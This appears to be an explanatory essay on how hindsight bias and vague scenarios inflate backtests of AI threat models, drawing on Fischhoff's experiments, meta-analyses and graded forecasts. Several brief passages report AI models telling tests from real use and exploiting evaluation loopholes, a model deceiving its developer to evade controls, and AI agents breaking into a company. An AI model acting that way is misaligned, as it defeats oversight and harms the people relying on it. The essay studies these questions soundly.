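# Hindsight bias in testing AI threat models against later incidents

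## What it means to test a threat model against later incidents

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how likely or foreseeable it was beforehand. It matters in AI safety because companies, governments and researchers write threat models, which describe in advance how AI systems might cause harm. After an incident, people reread these documents to judge whether the writers foresaw it. Their judgments tend to be too favourable because they already know what happened, and because loosely worded predictions fit many different events. People also remember the predictions that came true and forget the others. Anyone who reruns an old method after the event is also influenced by knowing about the event.

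### The terms, with an invented case

A threat model describes who or what could cause harm with or through an AI system, by what route, and to whom. A scenario is one specific story of harm that fits a threat model. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction for cybersecurity. In one of its threat models, developers without a security background use AI to build automated attack tools. In one of its scenarios, a talented developer uses language models to write an advanced ransomware program quickly and sells it to several criminals. The scenario fills in details that the threat model leaves open, such as the type of target or the time frame.

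Scenarios usually come out of an exercise, which may be an afternoon of brainstorming or a formal procedure. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies Systems Theoretic Process Analysis, a formal procedure that engineers use widely in aviation and other high-hazard industries and that produces a set of "loss scenarios". The exercise output is everything the exercise produced, including the scenarios that participants discarded. An incident is a documented harmful or near-harmful event involving an AI system. A backtest checks an earlier method or document against events that have happened since.

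Suppose that in March 2025 a hospital holds a two-day exercise about an AI assistant that will manage its appointments. The participants work from two threat models. In one, an outsider manipulates the assistant to get patient data. In the other, the assistant harms patients by carrying out an ordinary instruction badly. The participants write forty scenarios and publish the twelve they find most plausible, nearly all of them about outsiders. In one of the scenarios they drop, a clerk tells the assistant to clear a backlog and it cancels every appointment it cannot confirm.

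In January 2026 a software update changes how the hospital stores confirmations. The assistant treats hundreds of confirmed appointments as unconfirmed and cancels them, several patients miss treatment, and a newspaper reports the incident. A backtest would now compare the exercise output with the newspaper report to check whether any scenario describes what happened. None of the twelve published scenarios does, but the full set of forty includes a close match, with the right harm and the wrong trigger.

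### Why people want the test

Developers and governments use threat models to choose what to evaluate. In the process that Gekker and colleagues set out, someone first names the decision that an evaluation should inform and picks the threat models and scenarios relevant to it. From these, the evaluators derive the capabilities that would make a critical difference to an attacker and set the level at which each becomes dangerous. In their worked example, a decision maker worries about insiders, meaning software developers who work at critical infrastructure sites. The evaluators then don't need to test scouting the target from outside, because an insider already knows the place, and they concentrate on moving from one machine to another within the network. If the attack later comes from an outsider, the evaluators may have done everything right and still have measured the wrong skill, and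 their results would not show it.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, signatories whose models pose systemic risk commit to developing scenarios for each such risk, and then to evaluating their models and modelling the risk. They also commit to reporting serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The same companies therefore supply both the scenarios and many of the incident reports used to test a threat model against later incidents.

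An outside check has also become more valuable as testing before release has become harder. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that twelve companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025, but warn that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed. Incidents are the only evidence about the choice of threat models that does not start from somebody's idea of what could go wrong, as expert review and capability tests do.

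Safety engineers have wanted this kind of evidence for longer. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) notes that it is difficult to tell whether a hazard analysis method finds all the causes of a hazard. One way to check is to compare the causes it identified with the hazards reported over the system's lifetime. Researchers often compare methods with each other instead, for instance by counting the loss scenarios each yields. Counting favours the method that yields more scenarios, whether or not the extra ones ever happen.

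*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks listed in developers' model documentation and researchers' academic frameworks with the harms in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures. Developers and researchers both gave little space to fraud and manipulation, while malicious use and misinformation made up the largest share of incidents. Such a comparison can be useful for showing differences in emphasis, but it is not a backtest, because many of those incidents were already public when the developers wrote their documentation.

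### What the experts say about the evidence

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, probabilistic risk modelling and governance. It covers risk models for catastrophic misuse and parts of the loss-of-control problem. A risk model takes a scenario and adds numbers for how often someone attempts it, how likely each step is to succeed, and how large the harm would be. According to the paper, historical data can inform a risk model at the outset and can also be used for backtesting, which calibrates the model's predictions against past values.

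Workshop participants expected backtesting to be difficult even where relevant data exist. Sources vary widely in what they report, particularly about damage. Developers highlight their successes, not their failures. Records often show that something happened but give no detail on the tools or AI capabilities involved, and it is hard to tell how much of an event was due to the AI system and how much to people. The common portals for tracking software vulnerabilities, for example, typically omit AI's contribution even when other sources confirm it.

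There is a deeper obstacle. Actuaries can check a flood model against flood records, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not occurred, and nobody has documented the near misses well. Jackson and colleagues describe the resulting bind: nobody can show that a risk model is valid without outcomes to check it against, and the reason for building the model is to avoid those outcomes. They suggest partial substitutes. Modellers can vary the inputs and see whether the conclusions hold, or they can test one step of a scenario in a trial, for instance by measuring how much a model helps novice hackers. I̶n̶

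 both cases the check bears on the numbers inside a scenario. It cannot turn up a scenario that nobody wrote, and the same authors observe that no objective criteria exist for when a set of scenarios is sufficient.

*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) cites a count of 5,499 reports on 1,366 distinct incidents in the AI Incident Database in March 2026. That database and its main counterparts collect incidents from public news media, according to *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026), so they probably miss events that no journalist covers.

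The databases and the laws also disagree about what an incident is. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) shows that the OECD and the EU AI Act define incidents by harm that has occurred, while the AI Incident Database also includes near harm. California's SB 53 covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, even if nobody is harmed. The same event can therefore be an incident in one record and absent from another. Sidhu and colleagues add that AI, unlike mature high-risk fields, has no widely adopted system for collecting near misses. This gap can count for or against a method. For example, a scenario that almost came true may leave no trace, and the scorer will then count it as a false alarm, meaning a scenario that no incident matched in the period set for scoring.

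A threat model specifies a route to harm, but records of incidents with AI agents, systems that take actions through software tools, may not. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) compares several general repositories and finds that none has an explicit field for how an agent caused an incident. When a record gives no route, the judge has to supply one and may well choose the one in the threat model.

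### Three questions that people run together

"They should have seen it coming" can mean that the scenario appeared in a document, that the threat-modeling method would have produced it if someone had run it, or that people should have known. People tend to mix up these meanings after any large incident, including the July 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI agents.

Answering the question about the document requires written criteria for a match and a text with proof of its date. In the hospital's case, the answer depends on whether "the document" means the twelve published scenarios or all forty, and on whether a backlog and a software update count as the same cause. Someone can settle both points before any incident, which leaves a factual question that usually has a short answer.

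One document shows what one group came up with on one occasion. Another group following the same procedure might have published the story about cancelled appointments or might never have thought of it. Several runs by people who have only the information available before the incident would help show whether the method would have produced the scenario. Such people are hard to find afterwards, and a run by anyone else is a retrodiction, a "prediction" by someone to whom the outcome is available. A consultant who tells the hospital next door that the exercise "would have caught this" therefore needs more evidence than the first hospital's archive.

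Whether people should have known is partly a question about duty. Answering it requires evidence about the period before the incident: earlier failures at similar hospitals, warnings from staff or the vendor, other dangers that seemed just as pressing, and the effort needed to investigate them all. It also requires a standard of reasonable care, which historical records cannot supply. The answer matters legally. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) summarizes the EU AI Act as requiring providers of high-risk systems to have a risk management system capable of identifying "known and foreseeable risks". Hindsight affects this judgement through what the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff called creeping determinism, the tendency for a reported outcome to seem nearly inevitable in retrospect.

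The answers can differ. If three other hospitals had already lost appointments in the same way, the managers should have known, even if their exercise missed it. And the discarded scenario does not prove them negligent if it was one of dozens that looked equally likely. A single matching scenario does not on its own support the claim that the method works, as the organisers of an exercise will say, or that the managers were negligent, as their critics will say.

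### The five parts of a backtest

Every backtest combines five things, and each can tilt the result towards the method:

1. The archived output favours the method if someone edits it, or picks passages from it, after the incident.
2. The incident record favours the method if it omits the details that would have exposed a mismatch.
3. The matching rule, the written criteria that decide what counts as a match, favours the method if its terms are so broad that almost any incident would satisfy them.
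4. The judge who applies the rule favours the method if he or she knows the outcome while reading the scenarios, or has a stake in the method's success.
5. The set of scenarios and incidents counted favours the method if it leaves out false alarms, or misses, which are incidents that no scenario matched.

Several of these can go wrong together without bad faith. Huwyler sorts AI threats into nine domains and calls the taxonomy empirically validated because all 133 incidents he reviewed from the AI Incident Database fit into it. The largest domain, Misuse, contains 81 of them. It covers any use of an AI system for unintended, unethical or malicious purposes, a rule that few incidents could fail to meet. His literature search ran to November 2025, the month of the latest incidents in the review, and he had already used the same database to rank threats within each domain. The archived output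 was therefore no older than the events. It is also unclear which incidents he included, since the paper dates them once as May to November 2025 and once as 2019 to 2025.

Huwyler offers the taxonomy as a shared vocabulary for estimating losses, and having a category for every incident makes it useful for that. The fact that all 133 incidents fit the nine categories is much weaker evidence that someone who knew the categories in advance would have prepared for any of the incidents.

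A backtest of a scenario has to exclude every incident used to build it, because those incidents cannot also test it independently. Using past incidents to build scenarios is still sensible. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), for example, relies heavily on historical accounts and incident reports to keep its risk models close to real events.

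## How knowing the outcome changes the judge

Anyone who scores a threat model after an incident knows the outcome and can't easily set that knowledge aside. Baruch Fischhoff measured how such knowledge affects judgement in three experiments, which he reported in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003). Students read a short account of a situation and said how likely each of several outcomes had been, which is close to what a backtest judge does.

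### One war with four endings

In Experiment 1, students read a passage of about 150 words from a history book on the British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal, which began in 1814. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they fought bravely in mountains that suited their raids. The British commanders were used to war on the plains, their troops suffered from heat and cold, and their officers learned caution only after several defeats. The page listed four possible outcomes below the passage: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate without a peace settlement, and a stalemate with one.

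Fischhoff randomly assigned the students to five groups. One group read only the passage. Each of the other four read the passage with an extra sentence at the end that presented a different outcome as true, so three of the four groups read something false. He had chosen an obscure war so that nobody would notice. All the students then used the passage to assign probabilities totaling 100% to the four outcomes. They also rated how much each of twelve facts from the passage had mattered to the result, on a seven-point scale.

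| Outcome of the Gurkha war | Average probability from students who read no ending | Average probability from students who read that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate, peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff did the same with a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and with two psychotherapy cases, and he repeated two of the four stories with a second set of students. That gave him 24 comparisons between people who believed an outcome had happened and people who had read no ending. In all 24, those who believed the outcome had happened gave it a higher probability, by 10.8 percentage points on average, with a range of 3.6 to 23.4. Only 2.1% of the students who had read an ending called it certain, which fits Fischhoff's name for the effect, creeping determinism.

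The shift looks larger in odds, the chance of an event divided by the chance against it. The judged odds of a British victory rose from about 1:2 to about 4:3. Across the 24 comparisons, learning the outcome roughly doubled the odds people gave it, and the multiplier was greatest for outcomes that had looked unlikely. This matters for a backtest because people tend to ask whether anyone saw an incident coming when few had expected it.

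The students' ratings of the facts also changed with the ending. The officers' slow lesson in caution averaged 4.28 out of 7 among students who had read no ending, 5.78 among those who believed the British had won, and 4.11 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won. The remark that the campaign's beginning "was not glorious" averaged 4.50 with no ending and 5.89 with a Gurkha victory. Apart from the ending, the students had all read the same passage, but they disagreed about which parts of it had been warning signs.

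### Answering as if one did not know

One objection to Experiment 1 is that it may be reasonable to rate an event as more likely after learning that it happened, since that is some evidence about how such situations go. Fischhoff's other two experiments avoid this objection by asking questions that have a right answer.

In Experiment 2, 80 students in a statistics class read the same four stories, each with an ending, and Fischhoff told them to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. Their answers should have matched those of the people in Experiment 1 who really didn't know the ending. They were off by nearly as much as people who knew the ending and had not been told to ignore it. In 14 of 16 comparisons, their set of four probabilities was closer to the answers of people who knew the ending than to the answers of people who didn't. Their ratings of the facts were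 also influenced by the ending they were trying to ignore.

In Experiment 3, 94 students guessed how students at other universities, who had not known the ending, had answered. Guessers who did not know the ending either were quite accurate, with guesses on average within 3.5 points of what uninformed students in Experiment 1 had said. Those who had read an ending were much less accurate and credited the other students with foresight they had not had.

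| What the students did | Comparisons in which the known outcome got a higher probability | Average rise | One example: the likeliest outcome for a therapy patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged how likely the outcome had been (Experiment 1) | 24 of 24 | 10.8 points | 39.4% without the ending, 50.0% with it |
| Answered as if they did not know the ending (Experiment 2) | 13 of 16 | 9.2 points | 39.4% without, 57.3% with |
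| Guessed the answers of students who did not know it (Experiment 3) | 14 of 16 | 8.7 points | 39.2% without, 57.7% with |

The pattern has exceptions. Experiment 2 found almost no effect for a British victory in the Gurkha war (29.4% against 29.8%) and a small effect in the opposite direction for two other outcomes of the war. Fischhoff attributed this to sampling error, which is plausible with 15 to 20 students in a group.

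The consultant who tells the hospital next door that the exercise "would have caught" the cancelled appointments is in the same position as the informed students in Experiment 3. The consultant has to estimate what a group of people would have thought of in March 2025, but already knows from the newspaper what happened later.

### Forecasts that people had written down themselves

People might reconstruct their own earlier opinions more accurately than those of strangers. *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974; published in a journal in 1975) tested this around President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Before the visits, Israeli students put probabilities on fifteen possible outcomes of a trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once or the two superpowers agreeing on a joint space programme. Weeks or months afterwards, the researchers asked them, without having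 warned them, to write down the same probabilities again and to reconstruct any they could not remember. The students then marked which events they thought had happened.

In Fischhoff and Beyth's study, about three-quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened. This share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. For an event that a student had originally put at 20%, the study's fitted line predicts a remembered probability of about 61% if the student thought it had happened and about 20% if not. The direction of the effect is more reliable than these exact figures, because some points on the line rest on five or fewer judgements and only about half of the original students were in class for the second session. The effect was also weaker for events that had not happened, for which only 57%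 of students tended to remember lower probabilities than they had given.

The students believed that 10% of the events they had originally given no chance had happened. But hardly any of the events they remembered rating below 30% had happened. Fischhoff and Beyth give an example of how this can mislead a forecaster. She gives an event a 30% chance, sees it happen, and remembers having said 50%. She resolves to be ready next time for anything with a 50% chance, so the next 30% event surprises her again.

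Making a forecast did not protect the students from hindsight bias either. Students who had made no predictions, and later wrote down what they thought they would have said, erred in much the same direction. A written forecast therefore helps only if somebody goes back and reads it. After an incident, participants in an exercise will say "we talked about that" in good faith, but their memory is poor evidence that they did.

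### How the ending rearranges the facts

Fischhoff proposed that people immediately absorb the outcome into everything else they know about the situation. To make a coherent whole, they give more weight to the facts that fit the ending and less to the others. When later asked what they would have thought beforehand, they consult this revised picture because they no longer have the old one. He also considered two other mechanisms. People may reason backwards from the ending, which he compares to solving a maze from the exit, where one doesn't see the places one might have got lost coming in. Or they may start by assigning the outcome a probability of 100% and adjust downwards too little. He preferred the first account because making sense of what one hears is effortless, which explains why people don't notice the change.

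Later work supports the idea that hindsight bias depends on having facts that fit the outcome. In a review of the field, *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) describe an experiment in which people learned that a company's shares had risen or fallen. The thoughts about the company that then came to mind tended to match the result they had read. In *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias*, Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues (2016) describe an experiment about an invented battle. Knowing the winner produced hindsight bias when readers also learned something that explained the victory, such as better discipline among the troops, but not when they learned an irrelevant detail, such as the direction of a march. When the better-disciplined side lost, the bias reversed, and readers thought that an uninformed person would have found the reported result less likely than the alternative.

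According to Roese and Vohs, events that have a simple causal story produce more hindsight bias than ambiguous ones. A careful post-mortem gives an incident such a story, with a timeline and a root cause, so it will probably make the incident look more predictable than the raw logs would, even if every sentence in it is true. They also cite the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that people accept that the future has many possible causes and effects, but reduce the past to a single line from cause to outcome.

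### Learning from an incident is not the same thing

People can still reasonably change their minds after an incident. Fischhoff and Beyth illustrate this with an urn that holds red and blue balls in an unknown proportion. Four draws, with each ball returned to the urn, give two red and two blue. The fifth draw is blue. The chance of blue was 50% before that draw, and it is right to estimate a higher chance for the next one. If every proportion was equally likely at the start, the new estimate is 4 in 7, or about 57%.

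Someone who has seen the fifth draw can correctly say that the chance that the next ball is blue is 57%, but they are mistaken if they say they would have given 57% before that draw, because the evidence available then supported 50%. Roese and Vohs make the same distinction. Knowledge that comes from an outcome is useful for present and future decisions, but it misleads people when they use it to assess a decision that someone made without it.

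People can learn from an outcome and misremember their earlier judgements at the same time. *Hindsight bias through knowledge updating* (Kreis, Hermann and colleagues, 2025) set out to replicate a 2023 finding by Groß and colleagues. In the 2023 study, people who were taught facts about some objects misremembered their earlier guesses, but also made better guesses about new objects in the same domain. Some psychologists therefore regard the bias as a by-product of a memory that updates itself efficiently. If so, the people who learn most from an incident may be among the least reliable sources on what they knew before it.

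After the cancelled appointments, the hospital should add changes in data formats to its threat model. But a judge deciding whether the March 2025 exercise should have included them has to use only the information available at the time.

### Which effect spoils which question

Psychologists now separate three meanings of "I knew it all along". People may misremember their forecast ("I said it would happen"), feel that the event was inevitable ("it had to happen"), or feel that they could have foreseen it ("I knew it would happen"). Researchers measure misremembering by comparing the remembered forecast with a written one, and measure the two feelings by asking people to rate statements such as "no different outcome was possible" or "this was easily predictable". Roese and Vohs treat the three as levels that build on one another, with foreseeability at the top, while *Older and younger adults'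 hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* describes them as independent and able to occur singly or together. Roese and Vohs concede that few experiments have tested the separation.

Each form of hindsight bias most affects a different question in a backtest. Misremembering a forecast distorts judgments about whether the scenario appeared in the document, if anyone answers from memory. Checking the archived text almost completely removes this problem, although a judge may still read a loose sentence too generously.

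Judges who feel that an outcome was inevitable can't reliably judge whether the method would have produced the scenario. Once it seems obvious that an assistant would treat unfamiliar records as unconfirmed, it also seems obvious that any careful procedure would have produced that scenario. Archives can't correct this, because the question is about runs of the method that nobody carried out.

When an outcome feels foreseeable in hindsight, it is harder to judge fairly whether people should have foreseen it. Roese and Vohs open with a malpractice case in which a doctor had missed a tumour on an X-ray that looks normal to the unaided eye. A second doctor, who had a later X-ray with the tumour plainly visible, testified that the first should have seen it. Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007), in *Hindsight Bias*, report studies in which people watched a blurred image sharpen. Those who already knew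 what it showed thought that they, or others, could have recognised it much earlier than people really did. Someone who reads an AI system's old logs after an incident is likewise interpreting unclear evidence while already knowing the outcome.

Roese and Vohs expect a belief that one could have foreseen an event to strengthen the belief that it was inevitable, with little influence the other way. A panel that begins by asking who was to blame may therefore let its answer affect its verdict on the method, so it seems wiser to settle what the document contained first and leave blame until last.

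### How large the effect is

Researchers dispute the size of hindsight bias, though less than summaries of the research suggest. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and found an average correlation of .17 between knowing the outcome and judging it likely. They called this small and thought the bias might be less worrying than researchers commonly assumed. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, pooled 95 studies and found an average *d* of .39, with a 95% confidence interval from .36 to .42. Here *d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual answers.

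The two meta-analyses use different scales but nearly agree, since a correlation of .17 corresponds to a *d* of about .35 for two groups of equal size. Both also found a larger effect for almanac questions, such as the length of a river, than for real events or case histories. An AI incident is a real event, so the average across all studies may overstate the effect on someone judging one.

The replications of Fischhoff's own work disagree more sharply. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen, Kwan and colleagues, 2021) repeated Experiment 2 with 890 people and found the bias, with an average *d* of 0.60. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo, 2025), a preregistered replication of the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil, found no significant difference between people who knew the outcome and people who did not. An exploratory analysis pooling all its comparisons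 gave a *d* of 0.12. The abstract reports an interval of 0.07 to 0.37, which is not centred on 0.12 and may contain a misprint, so it is hard to say whether the pooled result rules out zero.

FORRT, a group that promotes open research, keeps an atlas of replications. Its page on *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists a third attempt, by Pinto in 2024, as failed. This may not be a separate failure, because the sentence FORRT quotes from Pinto matches one in the abstract by Seda and colleagues almost word for word, and both studies look for a link with symptoms of depression.

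One clear success and one clear failure with the same materials suggest that the effect depends on the readers and on how the stories come across in translation. The failure gives little reason to doubt that the effect exists, since Guilbault and colleagues drew on 95 studies with many kinds of material. But the difference between the two results is a reason not to apply a fixed correction, such as "subtract eleven points", to a judge's answers after an AI incident.

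### What a small shift does near a threshold

Even if the average effect is a third of a standard deviation, it can matter in backtests and inquiries. These usually require a yes-or-no judgement of whether the incident was foreseeable, and a small shift can change the answer. Ignoring the effect would be reasonable if people used the judgements as numbers on a scale.

Suppose that judges' impressions of how foreseeable an incident was follow a bell curve, and that a judge says "yes" when their impression passes some line. Knowing the outcome moves the whole curve up by *d* standard deviations but not the line. The share of judges who say "yes" then changes as follows.

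| Judges who would say "yes" without knowing the outcome | *d* = 0.12 (Seda and colleagues) | *d* = 0.35 (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, converted) | *d* = 0.39 (Guilbault and colleagues) | *d* = 0.60 (Chen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 64% | 65% | 73% |
| 16% | 19% | 26% | 27% | 35% |
| 2% | 3% | 4% | 5% | 7% |

With the effect size of .39 that Guilbault and colleagues report, about two in three judges who know the outcome call an incident foreseeable when only half would have done so without knowing it. If 16% would have called it foreseeable, the share rises to 27%. If five judges vote independently and the majority decides, the chance of a "yes" on the first incident rises from 50% to about 77%. Adding judges doesn't cancel the error, because hindsight biases them all in the same direction.

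The shift has very little effect when a case is far from the threshold, as the bottom row shows. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham independently reached a similar conclusion: between 0% and 7 to 27% of people may decide differently because of the bias, depending on how familiar the task is and what they learn about the outcome. Fischhoff's Gurkha war example includes one outcome for which the shift matters and one for which it doesn't. If "foreseeable" means more likely than not, the average judged probability of a British victory crosses the threshold, rising from 33.8% to 57.2%, while that of a Gurkha victory rises 17 points but stays below it.

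Organisers of a backtest don't convene a panel to decide whether an incident was foreseeable when the threat model describes it in detail or describes nothing similar. The cases that reach a panel are therefore disproportionately close ones, where a hindsight effect of a third of a standard deviation matters most.

### What helps the judge

The simplest remedy is to warn people about hindsight bias, but *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a retrospective on Fischhoff's paper, states that warnings have no discernible effect. Bernstein and colleagues cite several experiments with the same result. A ten-minute briefing on the bias at the start of a review may still help explain the rules that follow, but organisers should not count it as a safeguard.

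Telling people to ignore the outcome has had mixed results. In Fischhoff's Experiment 2, this instruction cut the average shift from 10.8 to 9.2 points, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* reports a larger reduction. People gave an outcome 58.85% on average under hindsight instructions, and the same people then gave it 49.22% under foresight instructions, although they still knew what had happened. That drop is about as large as the usual bias.

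Answering both questions in turn may have made it plain to them that the second called for a different number. That would not show that they had recovered their old view of which facts mattered, and a judge who merely knows that a lower figure is wanted can supply one. Still, it costs little to ask a judge "how likely does this look now?" and "how likely would it have looked then?" one after the other. (Telling a *language model* to ignore what it knows raises problems of its own.)

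Hindsight bias disappears when experimenters tell people that the answer they have just learned was wrong, according to Bernstein and colleagues. Blank and colleagues point out that this result comes from rather artificial quizzes. The method is also no use for testing threat models against real incidents, since nobody can persuade a judge that a well-reported incident never took place.

Asking people to argue for other outcomes is the best-supported remedy a review panel could use. Roese and Vohs conclude that it can reduce the bias if people consider other causal explanations for what happened. Blank and colleagues are more reserved. They report that such instructions have sometimes worked better than warnings, but that a sizeable reduction typically takes great effort. Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it than in other studies.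 They pooled different remedies and compared whole studies, so their result could hide a remedy that works among several that don't, but it is still a good reason to keep expectations modest.

The number of alternatives a judge is asked for may also matter. Blank and colleagues mention research in which how hard it felt to think up reasons had an effect separate from the quality of the reasons. A judge who struggles to produce a tenth alternative may conclude that there were no real alternatives, so asking for two or three is probably better than asking for ten.

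In the hospital's case, before rating anything, a judge would write down two or three other things that could have followed the software update. The assistant might have rejected the new records with an error message, or booked two patients into one slot. For each, the judge would then look for facts from before the update that pointed to it, as diligently as the reporters did for the cancellations. If the old minutes contain as many hints of double booking as of cancelled appointments, the hints of cancellation were not much of a warning.

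These remedies try to change how the judge thinks, and even the best of them only reduces the error. Other protections change what the judge sees, for instance by hiding which method produced a scenario, or replace the judge's decision with a matching rule set before the incident.

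## How vague scenarios come to fit events

Even a judge with no hindsight bias must decide how literally to read a scenario. Most scenarios allow several readings, from the exact events described to the general kind of problem they illustrate. After an incident, the judge can see which reading fits and may sincerely believe it is the one the writers meant.

### Several readings of one story

Someone could summarise the hospital's discarded scenario about cancelled appointments in at least four ways, each looser than the one before:

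- A clerk asks the assistant to clear a backlog, and it cancels every appointment it cannot confirm.
- The assistant wrongly cancels a large number of appointments.
- The assistant does a routine task badly, and patients miss care.
- The assistant harms patients.

The January 2026 incident, in which a software update made confirmed appointments look unconfirmed, fits every summary except the first. If the assistant had instead booked two patients into each slot, the last two summaries would fit. If it had given a patient's address to a violent former partner, only the last would. A judge using the last summary could report a match in all three cases.

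Judges can move from a detailed scenario to a loose summary of it without noticing, because the summary still sounds like a fair description. In a review of futurists' track records, the software engineer Dan Luu notes that admirers credit the inventor Buckminster Fuller with predicting Bitcoin. Fuller spoke of a future accounting system for wealth based on energy, and Bitcoin's "miners" spend energy to create coins. But the match leaves out nearly everything else Fuller said about the system, including that its wealth could only increase and that it would make the whole world successful.

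Threat models are also loose because they describe what *could* happen. Luu declined to score the physicist Michio Kaku's statements that something "may" happen, since they are true whether or not it does. The same goes for "an outsider could use the assistant to steal patient records". To test such a sentence, someone first has to turn it into a claim that the theft will happen by some date, or that it is more likely than other dangers.

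### What a match is worth

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a match supports a method:

likelihood ratio = P(match | the method has foresight) / P(match | it has none)

The numerator is the probability of a match if the method identifies coming incidents better than a simple baseline, such as copying scenarios from a generic risk list. The denominator is the probability of a match if it does no better. Multiplying this ratio by the odds, before seeing the match, that the method beats the baseline gives the updated odds.

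The probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose a method produces the scenario "An AI agent causes a security incident this year". Such incidents are common, so the scenario would match an event with probability 0.99 if the method had foresight and 0.95 if it didn't. A match is therefore only about 1.04 times as likely with foresight as without it. Someone who gave the method a 50% chance of having foresight should raise that to about 51% after a match.

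Another scenario specifies the kind of company, how the agent gets into its systems and which records it exposes. A method with foresight would match an incident this closely with probability 0.20, and a method without it with probability 0.01. The likelihood ratio is 20, so a match raises the probability that the method has foresight from 50% to 95%.

| Scenario (invented numbers) | Probability of a match with foresight | Probability without | Even odds after a match | Even odds after no match |
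|---|---|---|---|---|
| "An AI agent causes a security incident this year" | 0.99 | 0.95 | 51% | 17% |
| A specific company type, route and kind of record | 0.20 | 0.01 | 95% | 45% |

The last column comes from the same calculation with the probabilities of *no* match. A specific scenario that fails to come true is only weak evidence against the method, because even a method with foresight would fail four times in five. A vague scenario's failure would be strong evidence against the method, but vague scenarios almost never fail. About 73 independent vague matches would provide as much evidence as one specific match.

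Even for a detailed scenario, the ratio depends on the rule the judge applies. Suppose the judge accepts the scenario if any looser reading of it fits, down to "an AI agent causes a security incident". Every event that fits a stricter reading also fits the loosest one, so this rule amounts to accepting the loosest reading, and the ratio is 1.04. Someone who sees the detailed story beside the incident, under the word "match", is likely to assume a ratio closer to 20.

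### Four scores for Ray Kurzweil

Several people have graded some well-known predictions, and the scores depend heavily on who does the grading. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* has a chapter on what the world would be like in 2009. He has given two counts of his own correct predictions, 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147. The second count includes 12 predictions that he called "essentially correct" because they were off by only a year or two. Without those 12, the share he got right falls from 86% to 78%.

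For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong recruited volunteers to grade 172 predictions from Kurzweil's book on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. Another group did the same through Youtopia, a site that awards points for volunteer work. Luu later graded a list of Kurzweil's predictions from Wikipedia.

| Who graded | What they graded | Right | Wrong |
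|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 predictions | 86% | 14% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 predictions for 2009 | 42% true or weakly true | 46% false or weakly false |
| The Youtopia volunteers | The same book's predictions for 2009 | 30% true or weakly true | 57% false or weakly false |
| Luu | 59 predictions, for dates from 1985 to 2019 | 7% (4 of 59) | 93% |

Luu's 7% covers more than 2009, so part of the gap comes from the choice of list. He also gives a more generous figure of 7 out of 62, for readers who would count some doubtful cases. But most of the gap comes from how the graders interpreted similar sentences.

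Graders can differ on where a prediction begins and ends. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong's list split this into two predictions, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true, for one hit out of two. A grader who treated the sentence as one prediction would have recorded one miss. A reader commenting on the results pointed out that splitting can also add errors. If the first of four statements is wrong and the other three depend on it, Kurzweil may count one error where another grader counts four.

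Luu counted a prediction as true only if every part of it was true. Kurzweil predicted that people in 2009 would use personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Luu marked this false because only the book-sized ones had arrived. He also counted near misses as false, while Kurzweil allowed predictions to be off by a year or two.

Even a word like "is" can be vague. Another commenter on Armstrong's results asks whether "X is Y" means that X is always, usually, sometimes or at least once Y. The same commenter suggests that the volunteer graders and Kurzweil may disagree about the facts, because the volunteers may not have heard of a product that already exists, or Kurzweil may think a technology is more widespread than it is.

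Even a strict grader has to use judgement. Luu says he read predictions as written, and he gave Kurzweil credit for predicting that people would talk to their computers in 2009, although he thought the prediction was false in spirit. But he marked a prediction about computers making their own art as wrong for 2019 because it was "not even close in spirit", while conceding that it might be technically true.

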